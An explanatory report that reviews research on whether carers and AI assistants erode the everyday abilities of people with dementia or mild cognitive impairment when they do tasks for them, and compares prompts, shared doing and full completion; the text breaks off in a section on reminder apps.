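# AI assistants for people with cognitive decline: whether doing tasks for them erodes ability, and how to help instead

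## Cognitive decline, everyday tasks and kinds of help

Dementia is a decline in memory, reasoning or other thinking severe enough to interfere with everyday life. Many brain diseases and injuries cause it. Alzheimer's disease is the most common and contributes to 60–70% of cases, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026). Other forms include vascular dementia, dementia with Lewy bodies and frontotemporal dementia, and one person can have several at once. About 57 million people were living with dementia in 2021. Dementia has no cure and gets worse over time, though drugs can ease some symptoms and rehabilitation can improve daily functioning. Relatives and close friends provide much of the care, on average five hours a day.

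Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline that leaves everyday independence largely intact. Some but not all people who have it develop dementia.

How well a person manages everyday tasks separates mild cognitive impairment from dementia. Clinicians sort these tasks into two groups. Activities of daily living are basic self-care, such as washing, dressing and eating. "Instrumental" activities are harder tasks, such as cooking, shopping and paying bills, and people usually have trouble with these first. *Early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment and mild dementia* reports that people with mild impairment typically still manage alone, with slight trouble in complex activities. Once they have dementia, they typically need support with cooking, shopping and medication, and basic self-care is the last ability to decline.

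### Stages and test scores

Doctors often divide dementia into early, middle and late stages (or mild, moderate and severe). In the early stage, a person still does many things alone or with a little support. In the middle stage, they start to need help with washing, dressing and using the toilet, and in the late stage they need almost constant care. Alzheimer's Society's *Stages of dementia and progression* warns against relying too heavily on these stages. Symptoms can appear in a different order or not at all, and the same person may need help with one part of the day but manage another alone.

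The severity of cognitive decline is usually summarized as a score on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test marked from 0 to 30, where higher is better. The examiner asks the person for the date and place, gives them three words to remember, and has them do mental arithmetic, name objects, follow a simple instruction, write a sentence and copy a drawing.

*Mapping scores onto stages* compared MMSE scores with the Clinical Dementia Rating, a slower method that also draws on someone who knows the person well. It included 863 people, 524 of whom had probable Alzheimer's disease. The researchers set cut-offs using half of the group and checked them on the other half. Scores of 21–25 matched mild dementia, 11–20 moderate and 0–10 severe. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.76 for severe dementia and 0.62 for mild, but only 0.28 for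 "questionable" dementia (scores of 26–29). The MMSE therefore identifies a person's broad stage fairly well once dementia is clear, but does badly at the border, where many people with mild cognitive impairment would fall.

A score on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a limited guide to whether someone can manage everyday tasks such as making lunch, and the test includes no such tasks. *Assessing dementia severity*, from an Australian prescribing guideline, reports only a moderate correlation between MMSE score and loss of everyday function in Alzheimer's disease. It adds that the test does not suit people with little schooling, poor literacy or impaired senses. The MMSE also barely tests executive function, the planning, starting and ordering of actions, which everyday tasks depend on heavily. Of two people who both score 18, one may cook and dress alone in a familiar house while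 the other needs help with both. An assistant that set its level of help from the score would give at least one of them too much or too little.

### Why old routines outlast recent events

Such differences arise partly because there are several kinds of memory. Episodic memory holds events, such as what happened this morning or who came to visit. Procedural memory holds skills that a person can use without recalling having learned them, like riding a bicycle or tying a shoelace. Alzheimer's disease usually damages the hippocampus and nearby regions early, and the brain needs these to store new events. Practised skills rely more on the cerebellum and on structures deeper in the brain, which the disease tends to damage later.

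A woman with cognitive decline who has made tea in the same kitchen for forty years may still fill the kettle, warm the pot and reach for the right cupboard without looking. Ten minutes later, she may be unable to say whether she has had any tea. Her procedural memory still works, but she has lost most of her episodic memory. If her son replaces the stove-top kettle with an electric one, her old routine no longer fits, and learning a new one relies on episodic memory.

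*Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* (Hanniffy and Kelly, 2025) treats everyday activities as chains, in which finishing one step prompts the next. A person with dementia may still know every step of an old routine but be unable to start it, or may stop partway through. To an observer, this looks the same as having forgotten how to do it. The pattern also varies with the disease. According to the Alzheimer's Society, memory loss is common in early Alzheimer's but very uncommon in early frontotemporal dementia.

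### Four explanations of one sight

Ability is what a person can do without help under good conditions. Performance is what the person actually does from day to day, which may fall short of their ability. Relatives and care staff see performance, and they see hardly any of it if they always do the task for the person.

Ruth, an invented case, is 80 and has middle-stage Alzheimer's disease. She dressed herself until last winter, but now she sits on the bed in her nightdress until her husband, Alan, comes in and dresses her. The obvious explanation is that she has lost the skill because of the disease. That may be right, but there are three other possible explanations.

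Excess disability is the part of a person's dependence that the illness does not explain and better conditions can reverse. The term applies whatever the cause, which may be pain, bad light, low mood or a rushed routine. Hanniffy and Kelly, following the psychologist Tom Kitwood, emphasize other people's low expectations, which leave someone with dementia few chances to do what they still can.

Learned dependency is dependent behaviour that persists because helpers respond to it and ignore or override independent behaviour. Alan comes and talks to Ruth when she sits still, but when she reaches for a sleeve, he takes it from her because they are late. On this account, her ability is intact and only her performance has dropped.

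The disuse effect is the loss of a skill from lack of practice rather than from the illness. Here, Ruth has actually lost some of her ability to dress herself because Alan has been dressing her for months.

Each explanation implies something different about what would happen if Alan did less:

| Explanation | Why Ruth does not dress | If Alan steps back |
|---|---|---|
| The illness itself | Brain damage stops her ordering the steps or handling the clothes | She gets stuck, and weeks of practice change little |
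| Excess disability from poor conditions | Her shoulder hurts, the room is dim and the wardrobe is crammed | Little changes until someone deals with the shoulder, the light and the wardrobe; then she soon does more |
| Learned dependency | Waiting brings Alan, and trying brings nothing | She may wait longer or call out at first; once he responds to her attempts, the skill returns quickly and nearly whole |
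| Disuse effect | She has not practised for months | She is slow and clumsy, then improves over weeks, perhaps not to her old level |

These predictions follow from the definitions. How often each one holds is a matter for experiments with carers.

The explanations also overlap. Learned dependency is one source of excess disability, and disuse counts as excess disability only to the extent that practice can restore the skill. One can also lead to another. The illness makes Ruth slow, so Alan steps in, and she learns to wait and therefore stops practising. One trial morning would not separate these causes, because a skill destroyed by the disease and a skill weakened by disuse look the same on the first day. Only practice can distinguish them, and the disease keeps advancing in the meantime.

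If a change happens over a day or two, the Alzheimer's Society advises calling a doctor or nurse quickly, because an infection or a stroke may be the cause.

### Kinds of help, from weakest to strongest

Alan has options between dressing Ruth and leaving her to dress herself. Kinds of help can be roughly ranked by how much of the task the person still does.

1. Changed surroundings. Alan lays the clothes on the bed in the order in which they go on, and says nothing. A sign that points the way to the bathroom is help of the same kind.
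2. A reminder. He tells Ruth that it is time to get dressed. She has to know how.
3. A prompt. This is a word, gesture, picture, demonstration or touch that leads her to do the next step: "This arm goes in here." Prompts have their own order of strength, with a few words at the weak end and a guiding hand at the strong end.
4. Shared doing. Ruth puts on the blouse and Alan does up the buttons.
5. Full completion. Alan, or some device, carries out the whole task.

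The scale applies more to the steps of a task than to people. Hanniffy and Kelly break "putting on a jumper" into choosing what to wear, holding the jumper the right way up, getting the head and arms through, and settling it on the body. Ruth might need someone to choose for her but no help after that. If Alan sees only that Ruth gets stuck at the wardrobe, he will probably take over all four steps.

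A person's stage of illness gives only a first guess at the right level of help, because the stages themselves are only a guide. According to the Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group, people in the early stage do most self-care alone, people in the middle stage may need reminders or prompts, and people in the late stage need daily help with eating, bathing and dressing.

### What AI assistants do at the end of 2026

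AI assistants now offer nearly every kind of help on this scale. The most familiar, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer questions, give reminders and hold conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users.

In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who use AI of this sort. They interviewed 31 directly and relied on family members or doctors for the other 14. About half used assistants that answer medical questions, 28 used health-management apps, 15 used conversational training exercises and 12 used companionship programs. Participants had to have used such technology recently, so the figures don't measure how common its use is among people with cognitive impairment.

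Answering a question can fall at different points on the scale of help, depending on how the system does it. One man whom Meng and colleagues interviewed had forgotten where he had put his medicine. The system gave him a prompt by asking him to think about whether he had opened a particular drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered. If it had named the drawer, it would have done all the remembering for him, which is full completion of a small mental task.

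Some assistants are built for people with dementia. The best known is probably Wispy, the voice in a pair of smart glasses from the London firm CrossSense. A camera in the glasses identifies nearby objects, and Wispy talks the wearer through using them. In *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia*, Elton (2026) watched Carole Greig, a 71-year-old with early-stage dementia who lives alone, make tea this way. Wispy told her that the kettle had boiled, reminded her to pour the water carefully, and said the milk was in the fridge. These are spoken prompts on the scale above, because Greig did all the physical work herself. Elton also describes her as still very independent, and one visit is not enough to tell which of the prompts she needed.

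CrossSense won the £1 million Longitude Prize on Dementia in March 2026 and plans to release the glasses to the public in early 2027. Nesta, whose prize unit ran the competition, says in *AI smart glasses companion announced as winner* that Wispy learns each wearer's routines and adapts as the dementia progresses. De Poli, Knapp and colleagues (2026), who evaluated the finalists independently, are more cautious in *Innovation by Design*. They argue that even a carefully designed product makes assumptions about the user's digital skills, thinking and access to support, and whether the benefits last in ordinary homes is still unknown.

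The other finalists help in different ways:

- AUTONOMOUS learns a person's habits from sensors and prompts them through daily routines.
- Memory Aid looks like an old-fashioned telephone and gives spoken and written reminders.
- Supersense watches for daily patterns at home, without cameras, and sends updates to the family.
- Theora 360 is a smartwatch that tries to predict falls.

Supersense falls outside the scale because it helps relatives know how the person's day is going and does not help the person with tasks.

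Families can already buy some products of this general kind. SimpleC (2026), a company in Atlanta, announced personalised daily support for ageing and dementia in the home from 1 August 2026. *Integration of an Automated Conversational Service Incorporating Speech Analysis* (Serban and Vaidyanathan, 2026) describes an automated service on trial in British smart homes. The service talks with people with dementia, handles simple queries and analyses their speech for signs of decline. Deployment began in late August 2026, and one aim is to reduce the time staff spend on phone calls.

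The newest ability of AI assistants is acting through a user's own accounts, which belongs at the strong end of the scale. OpenAI launched such agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. They compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the start-up Instinct. Dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*.

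These products are for the general public, but they take on instrumental activities that dementia disturbs early, such as shopping and dealing with bills. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that for now the user's part in a purchase is to review the items and the total, pick a card and approve the payment with a face or fingerprint check. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Even now, approving a finished basket is far less demanding than noticing that the milk has run out, remembering which brand one likes and finding it.

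Dots can also take over noticing that something needs to be done. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises an assistant that finds ways to help before the user asks. In its first example, an internet bill goes up unexpectedly, and the agent catches the increase and looks for a better deal, whether or not the customer has read the bill.

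## What happens when carers do the task

People often say that doing too much for someone with dementia makes them worse. For Ruth and Alan, that could mean any of three things:

1. Full completion lowers performance. Ruth does less while Alan dresses her, and she would do more if he stopped.
2. Full completion causes lasting loss of skill, through the disuse effect. Ruth can no longer dress herself, even with good light, no pain and plenty of time.
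3. Full completion speeds the illness. Ruth's Alzheimer's disease advances faster than it would have done if she had gone on dressing herself.

Each claim needs different evidence. If only performance has dropped, it should recover within days once helpers stop taking over. If the loss is lasting, people whose helpers took over should do worse than people whose helpers held back, even when both groups try the task under the same good conditions. To show that the illness itself has sped up, researchers would have to measure thinking or the brain repeatedly over a long period. Nearly all the research is about performance, and most of it took place in nursing homes.

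### The jigsaw experiment

*Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer, 1982) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 72 nursing home residents to three groups and used a simple jigsaw puzzle as the task. Residents in one group had a helper who worked on the puzzle with them. Those in another group got encouragement but no practical help, and the researchers left the third group alone. When the residents later tried a puzzle by themselves, the helped group did worse than the group left alone.

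The people left alone had no encouragement and no practice, yet they still did better than those who had help. So the help itself seems to have done some harm, since encouragement could explain only why the encouraged group did better than the helped group. Disuse is an unlikely cause, because a skill wouldn't fade over a few short sessions with a puzzle. More likely, residents took the help as a sign that they couldn't do the puzzle, or learned that they needn't try.

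The experiment is weak evidence, though. With about 24 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a large difference (roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation), and small trials that do find a difference tend to exaggerate it. Some of the p-values were marginal, so the results could be due to chance. Doing a jigsaw is also not much like dressing, which a person has done every day for seventy years. Avorn and Langer studied nursing home residents in general, not people with diagnosed dementia. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with people who have dementia, although it would be cheap.

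### How staff respond to independence

For *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (Barton, Baltes and Orzech, 1980), the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues had observers follow 36 residents and 17 staff members through morning care over 23 days. The observers recorded 1,428 actions in order, 563 by residents and 865 by staff, to see which actions tended to follow which.

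The residents most often acted independently, doing part of their own care, while staff most often supported dependence, for example by taking over. When a resident did something independently, staff were more likely to support dependence than independence. When a resident behaved dependently, staff usually helped. Barton and colleagues inferred that staff were keeping dependent behaviour going, and that independent behaviour survived for other reasons, perhaps because residents found it satisfying in itself.

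*On the social ecology of dependence and independence in elderly nursing home residents*, a follow-up with 40 residents, found that staff reliably gave support when residents were dependent in self-care but had no consistent response when they were independent. Staff in this study ignored independence more than they discouraged it, but either pattern could produce learned dependency.

The pattern also occurs outside institutions. In 1992 Baltes and Hans-Werner Wahl observed older people living at home and found that the people around them responded readily to dependent behaviour.

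This can happen even when carers are kind. Galik (2010), in *Function-Focused Care for LTC Residents with Moderate-to-Severe Dementia*, points out that nursing home staff are often under pressure to avoid outbursts during care, so they distract the resident and finish quickly. Sometimes the routine leaves residents nothing to do. Bleijlevens, den Ouden and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a Nursing Intervention on Physical Activity and Independence*, describe a standard nursing home breakfast where the sandwiches arrived fully prepared and residents could not choose what to eat.

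Observation can show that the conditions for learned dependency are common, but not how much dependency they cause. A nurse who does up the buttons after a resident has managed the sleeves may have judged correctly that the resident can't do buttons. To find out whether the help itself causes dependency, researchers have to change what the nurse does.

### Changing morning care for five days

In a study published in 1999, researchers observed morning care in five Pittsburgh nursing homes, using a computer to log in real time what carers and residents did. The 84 residents had probable or possible Alzheimer's disease and an average MMSE score of 6.07, well within the severe range. Carers worked as usual for five days. For the next five days, each resident had an individual plan to identify the skills they still had and encourage them to use those skills. The plan then continued for 15 more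 days to make the regained skills habitual.

Under the plan, residents spent a larger share of each session dressing themselves, both with and without assistance. They participated more in their care overall and were less disruptive, and carers spent a smaller share of the session giving physical help. These gains appeared within the first five days and held for the next three weeks.

The researchers concluded that the plan relieved excess disability rather than teaching people to dress again, because the residents improved within days and then held steady. People with dementia this severe can store very little new information, so relearning a chain of steps should take many repetitions and produce slow improvement. The obvious explanation is that the residents had the skills all along and usual care gave them little chance to use them. If so, usual care had lowered their performance without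 destroying those particular skills. They may still have lost other skills to the illness or to disuse.

The study had no separate comparison group, and it measured time, which is an imperfect guide to independence because a resident who struggles with a sleeve for ten minutes spends more time dressing than one who needs two minutes. Some of the gain may also have come from extra attention. Still, people with severe dementia don't normally start dressing themselves again within a week, so the natural course of the illness probably doesn't explain the whole change.

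The new approach took considerably more staff time than usual care. If the plan had retrained residents, a home could have spent that extra time only once, but if the gain came from better conditions, the home has to keep providing them every morning. A nurse with eight people to dress before breakfast finishes sooner by doing the whole task for each of them, even if this leaves them more dependent. This trade-off could be quite different for an automated assistant that can wait at almost no cost.

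Two smaller studies had similar findings. *Excess disability during morning care in nursing home residents with dementia* (Rogers, 2000) compared usual care with a more rehabilitative style in 17 residents. Giving them more chances to act, and replacing physical help with spoken prompts, reduced excess disability without increasing disruptive behaviour. This too took more time. Residents also made appropriate requests for help, which suggests that carers can leave them in charge of a task such as dressing and still help when asked.

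Wells (2000), in *Effects of an abilities-focused program of morning care on residents*, followed 40 residents with dementia for six months. Staff on one unit learned to organize morning care around what residents could still do, while staff on three other units gave their usual care. Residents on the trained unit became less agitated and functioned better than the others, and their carers were more relaxed. Because only one unit received the training, other changes there, such as a good new manager, could have contributed.

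### Larger and longer trials

Five days can uncover hidden ability in people with severe dementia, but larger trials have given much less encouraging evidence that teaching staff to step back leaves residents noticeably more independent months later.

The most direct test is a Dutch trial, *Effectiveness of the 'SELF-program' on nurses' activity encouragement behavior* (2024), with 287 nurses and 241 residents on 28 nursing home wards. Randomly chosen wards received a programme that taught nurses to encourage residents to do more of their own care. On questionnaires, nurses' encouragement rose on these wards relative to the others, by about half a standard deviation at three months and somewhat less at nine. Residents' self-reliance did not differ significantly. It fell slightly less on the trained wards, by 0.25 of a standard deviation at three months and 0.29 at six (p = 0.07 both times).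 A benefit of that size would be worthwhile, but the trial can't rule out that there was no benefit.

The review *What do we know about nursing practice in relation to functional ability* describes an earlier Dutch trial of 87 nursing home residents with dementia. In one group, staff encouraged residents to do as much of their own self-care as they could throughout the day. Another group had exercise classes, and a third had both. After six months, none of the programmes had improved everyday functioning. But the residents were split among four groups, which left too few in each to detect a modest benefit.

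Results from people's own homes are also disappointing. Reablement is home care that encourages older people to do things themselves rather than having them done for them. Metzelthin, Rooijackers and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness Of A Staff Training Program To Stimulate Physical Activity In Homecare*, tested reablement training with 10 home-care teams and 264 clients. After a year, clients of the trained teams were no more active and functioned no better. The training hadn't clearly changed the staff's confidence or expectations either, so it may not have changed the care much. The trial excluded people with serious cognitive problems, according to its protocol, *Effects, costs and feasibility of the 'Stay Active at Home' Reablement training programme*, so it is only indirect evidence about dementia.

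The most worrying result comes from New Zealand. In *Does a functional activity programme improve function, quality of life, and falls*, Kerse, Peri and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 41 care homes, with 682 residents, to an activity programme or to social visits. In the activity homes, a nurse helped each resident choose a goal and built a plan from everyday movements, which care assistants were supposed to supervise. For instance, someone who found it hard to get out of a chair might start by standing up five times, twice a day.

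After a year, the programme had made no difference overall to function, quality of life or falls. Residents with normal cognition may have kept slightly more function over the first six months, losing 0.8 points where the comparison group lost 2.2. Those with impaired cognition did no better, and possibly worse:

| Residents with impaired cognition | Start | 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Function score, activity programme (higher is better) | 46.7 | 42.5 |
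| Function score, social visits | 47.1 | 46.8 |
| Marked depressive symptoms, activity programme | 42% | 64% |
| Marked depressive symptoms, social visits | 38% | 36% |

The gap in function could be chance, but the gap in depression is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.004), even though depression was a secondary outcome in a subgroup. Kerse and colleagues suggest that setting goals may require normal cognition. Seeing a plan on the bedroom wall may have kept reminding people of something they couldn't manage, though the trial didn't test this.

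The trial is weaker evidence about full completion than it first appears, because the programme added exercises to the day and did not set out to change who did the washing and dressing. Also, 44% of residents in the activity homes did few or none of their sessions. The trial does show that a well-meant push for independence can fail and may make people with impaired cognition unhappier.

Trials of function-focused care have had better results. In this approach, staff learn to involve people in physical activity and everyday tasks at the highest level they can manage. Boltz (2021), in *The Impact of FFC-AL-EIT on Resident and Setting Outcomes*, reports less decline in function over a year in a study of 794 residents of 85 assisted-living communities, which provide less care than nursing homes. The benefits look narrower for people with more severe dementia. Galik, Resnick and colleagues (2020),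 in *Optimizing Physical Activity and Decreasing Care-Resistant Behaviors Among Nursing Home Residents*, ran a randomised trial with 336 people whose MMSE scores averaged 7.8. They also aimed to improve function, but the gains they report after four months are in physical activity and cooperation with care.

Severity also mattered in a recent Australian trial of reablement. *Effectiveness of the Interdisciplinary Home-bAsed Reablement Programme (I-HARP)* (Jeon, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) followed 116 people with dementia living at home, each with a family carer. Half received home visits from an occupational therapist and a nurse, support for the carer and small changes to the home over four to six months. Carers' ratings of independence, on a 100-point scale, fell in both groups. At the end of the programme, the treated group was 3.2 points better off (95% confidence interval from 3.3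 points worse to 9.8 points better).

Jeon and colleagues then divided people by severity. Among the 66 with mild dementia, the treated group scored 9 points higher than the comparison group at the end of the programme and 12 points higher at the 12-month follow-up. Among those with moderate or severe dementia, the treated group scored 4 and then 7 points lower, though both differences could be due to chance. The researchers made this split after the main result, and the carers doing the rating knew who had received the programme. The findings are a good reason to run a trial in mild dementia, but they aren't conclusive.

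Carers often take over tasks because they fear the person will fall. The evidence is fairly reassuring. *Function-Focused Care and Its Association With Adverse Events* (Boltz, 2025) found no increase in falls at one or six months among older hospital patients who received function-focused care. In the I-HARP trial, the treated group had 93 falls in a year and the comparison group 252, possibly because the programme also removed hazards from the home.

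Gains appeared within five days in Pittsburgh but were hard to find in larger trials, probably because the larger programmes changed daily care much less. In Pittsburgh, each resident had an individual plan every morning, with observers in the room. In the trial of 87 residents, a few "ambassadors" from each ward attended three teaching sessions and then passed on the training. The New Zealand trial is some evidence against this explanation, because residents who did more of their exercises improved no more than the others. But doing exercises is not the same as having a carer hold back from helping.

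The studies also used different measures. The Pittsburgh observers recorded what residents did while carers were encouraging them to use their skills, but most of the larger trials scored general function, which falls anyway as dementia advances. The early studies had weaker designs too, so they probably overstated the benefit somewhat.

The claim that carers lower a person's performance of a task by doing all of it for them is well supported, at least in nursing homes. It is much less certain that training carers to hold back makes people more independent in general. *Embracing Reablement as an Essential Support Approach for Dementia Care* (2024), a position paper in favour of reablement, accepts that reablement can increase or maintain independence in dementia only to a limited extent, and suggests that self-direction, participation and well-being may be better goals.

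### Whether the skill is lost for good

The evidence on whether people suffer a lasting loss of ability when carers do a task for them is indirect, because a direct test would be hard to justify. Researchers would have to arrange for carers to do a task for some people for months, then see whether those people could still do it.

Some of the evidence counts against a large disuse effect. The fast recovery in Pittsburgh suggests that people keep many skills even after others have done the tasks for them for a long time. The follow-up by Baltes's group also found similar behaviour in residents who had lived in the home for different lengths of time. If staff were steadily reducing people's skills, long-term residents should have been more dependent than newcomers, though the groups may not have been comparable, since the frailest residents die sooner. A disuse effect should also make the gap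 in the SELF-program trial widen over time, but the possible benefit barely grew between three and six months. Six months may be too short to see this.

The best evidence for lasting loss concerns physical ability. Doctors use the term deconditioning for decline after prolonged inactivity, such as bed rest, and hospital patients with dementia are especially at risk. Boltz, Mogle and colleagues (2023) studied 455 patients and their relatives in *Testing an Intervention to Improve Posthospital Outcomes in Persons Living With Dementia*. On some wards, a nurse worked with patients and their families to keep the patients active, and stayed in touch by phone after discharge. Six months later, those patients had 2.4 times the odds of having returned to their earlier level of function, according to their relatives.

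*The Impact of FFC-AC-EIT Upon Patient Outcomes* (Resnick, Boltz and Kuzmik, 2025) found no benefit at discharge in another 455 patients with dementia, but did find one a month later. A meta-analysis, *Physical activity interventions for hospitalised people living with dementia* (2025), also found less decline in basic self-care at three months, but rated its evidence as low or very low certainty.

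So someone whom staff always lift out of a chair could plausibly lose the strength to stand up. But that is different from forgetting how to dress or pay a bill, and no study described here shows that people with dementia permanently lose the know-how for a familiar task because someone else has been doing it. Almost all of this research concerns washing, dressing and moving about, rather than the shopping and paperwork that people tend to hand over first.

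The possibility still deserves some weight. If Alan leaves more of the dressing to Ruth and her skill was never in danger, he loses some time in the mornings, but if he keeps dressing her and the skill fades, her illness will make it harder each month to relearn.

### Whether the illness speeds up

The evidence is weakest for the claim that doing whole tasks for people speeds their illness. The trials above measured function, activity, mood and falls. Jeon and colleagues also tested cognition, but only at the start, so they could not measure how it changed. A link between receiving more help and declining faster would be weak evidence, because people who are declining faster need more help.

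Jeon and colleagues note that people with mild dementia in their programme had 59% less decline in daily function over 12 months than the comparison group. That figure comes from the split by severity that the researchers made afterwards, and it measures what people did each day. Daily function can improve because a therapist has fitted a grab rail or persuaded a husband to wait, even while the disease progresses at the same pace. Jeon and colleagues compare the 59% with the 36% and 40% reported over 18 months for lecanemab and donanemab, two drugs that clear a protein called amyloid from the brain, but this does not show that home visits slow Alzheimer's disease better than the drugs do.

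The same confusion can arise in a clinic, because doctors judge the stage of dementia partly by how much help a person needs. If Alan starts dressing Ruth and tells the doctor, she may appear to have moved to a later stage, even if nothing in her brain has changed since her last appointment.

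## Whether the effect carries over to AI assistants

The research on carers is only a partial guide to AI assistants. Ruth may wait for Alan partly because she likes his company in the morning, which software that pays a bill doesn't offer. An assistant can also do a task every time, which could remove the occasional chances Ruth gets to try it herself when Alan is out or asleep.

Researchers have begun to test directly how using AI affects people's own abilities. They use the term "cognitive offloading" for using an external aid, such as a list, a calculator or an AI system, to reduce mental work. Nearly all of their studies involve healthy adults or students, so applying the findings to people with dementia needs justification.

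Peter, another invented case, is 74 and has mild cognitive impairment. He has paid the household bills for fifty years, and an AI agent has just taken over the job. The argument that this will harm him has four premises:

1. Peter keeps the skill of paying bills only if he practises it.
2. The agent takes that practice away.
3. Nothing else he does replaces it.
4. Losing the skill matters to him.

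If any of these is false, the argument fails for Peter's bills, though it may still hold for another person or another task.

### Whether unused skills fade

The best-known evidence comes from doctors in Poland who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI tool that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, in the live video, but the doctors had it only on some days. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after.

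This observational study compared different patients in two periods, and anything else that changed in the clinics around that time could have contributed to the result. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

Even if the tool did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still doing colonoscopies, some of them without AI, and three months is a short time to forget a procedure they had done thousands of times. The researchers suggest that people who get used to such tools become less motivated and less focused when working without them. That would lower their performance but leave their ability largely intact.

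A study of accountants is closer to Peter's situation. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, studied a group who had used an automated accounting system (not an AI one) for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is only one group in one line of work, but the system had done the whole task for them, and they seem to have lost the know-how itself.

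So the first premise is plausible for paperwork. Peter's fifty years of practice may protect him somewhat, although Cash, Kelly and colleagues list the effect of earlier skill on later decay as an open question in *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026). The steps for paying bills also change more than those for tying a shoelace, because suppliers redesign their websites and banks add security checks. Someone who stops for two years has to learn the changes as well as remember the old routine.

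Cash and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. Skills are learned ways of doing particular tasks, such as arithmetic or flying a plane. Basic cognitive abilities are general capacities that many skills rely on, such as working memory and selective attention. People who train on a memory or attention task generally get better at that task and little else, so basic abilities seem hard to change through practice. Cash and colleagues infer that these abilities may also be hard to damage by offloading, which would limit how far the harm spreads.

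The inference isn't certain, because an ability that is hard to improve could still be easy to damage. Schooling also appears to raise basic abilities modestly, and nobody has studied people who hand tasks to AI for decades. But if the inference is roughly right, Peter risks losing the skill of paying bills, not his memory in general. The inference also doesn't support the idea that handing over the bills would speed up a disease such as Alzheimer's.

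### Whether assistants take the practice away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments on this, with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had an assistant running GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, and then the researchers removed it without warning. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

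Everyone did the last three problems without the assistant. People who had used it earlier solved 57% of them on average, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. They also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%), even though there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

That gap is probably too large. The researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without the assistant but only 6 of the 191 with it. The comparison group therefore lost many of its weakest members.

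The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared. The unaided solve rates were 71% and 77%, and the effect shrank from 0.45 of a standard deviation to 0.20. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. In a third experiment, with 201 people and reading comprehension questions, the solve rates were 76% and 89%, and the skip rates were 8% and 1%. The effect looks real, but its size is uncertain and may be fairly small.

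Part of the gap may also be improvement that the assisted group missed rather than skill it lost. In the second experiment, the comparison group did about as well on the final three-step problems as on the early one-step test problems, presumably because it had been practising in between. Missing some improvement at fractions is no great loss for a healthy adult. The same practice might only slow the loss of ability in someone with cognitive decline, and missing it could matter more, though the experiments did not test this.

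The participants also gave up sooner, much as the helped residents in Avorn and Langer's jigsaw experiment did worse alone. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. People may get used to tasks taking seconds, so working alone feels like more effort than it used to. They may also never find out what they can do, because they have had no chance to struggle and succeed.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants about this and compared the answers with their unaided results:

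| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Solve rate, unaided | Skip rate, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Not at all | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Had no assistant (comparison group) | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no assistant, and the harm was concentrated among those who asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison was not randomised. Those who ignored the assistant did better than people without one, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. People who asked for answers may likewise have cared less about the task. The groups had scored similarly on the early test, but its three one-step problems were too easy to distinguish them well.

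A school experiment gives better evidence on this point because it randomised the kind of help. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high school students an AI tool that would solve their maths practice problems for them. Others had an AI tutor that probed what they knew and filled in gaps without giving the answers, and a third group had no AI. As Cash and colleagues describe the results, students with the answer-giving tool did better than the third group during practice but worse on a later test without AI. Students who had the tutor did no worse on the test than those who never had AI. (Liu and colleagues put it more cautiously, saying that the tutor partly reduced the harm.)

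MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (2026) describes the same pattern over a longer period. For four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were genuine. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of them nevertheless felt they were improving. The decline is less certain than the randomised results above because it is based on scores for different news items, drawn from a pool of only about 50. Chatbots that asked guiding questions slowed people down, but people did better alone after using them than after using chatbots that supplied the answer.

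All of this supports the second premise for assistants that do the whole task. Having an agent pay Peter's bills every month is equivalent to typing "answer?" each time. The premise is much weaker for an assistant that only reminds him to pay them himself.

### Reminder apps as a test case

Reminder apps take over prospective memory (remembering to do something at the right time) and leave the rest of the task to the person. Michael Scullin, a psychologist at Baylor University, led a four-week trial, *Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning* (2022), with 52 people who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Some learned to use a reminder app, and others to record their plans with a voice recorder app.

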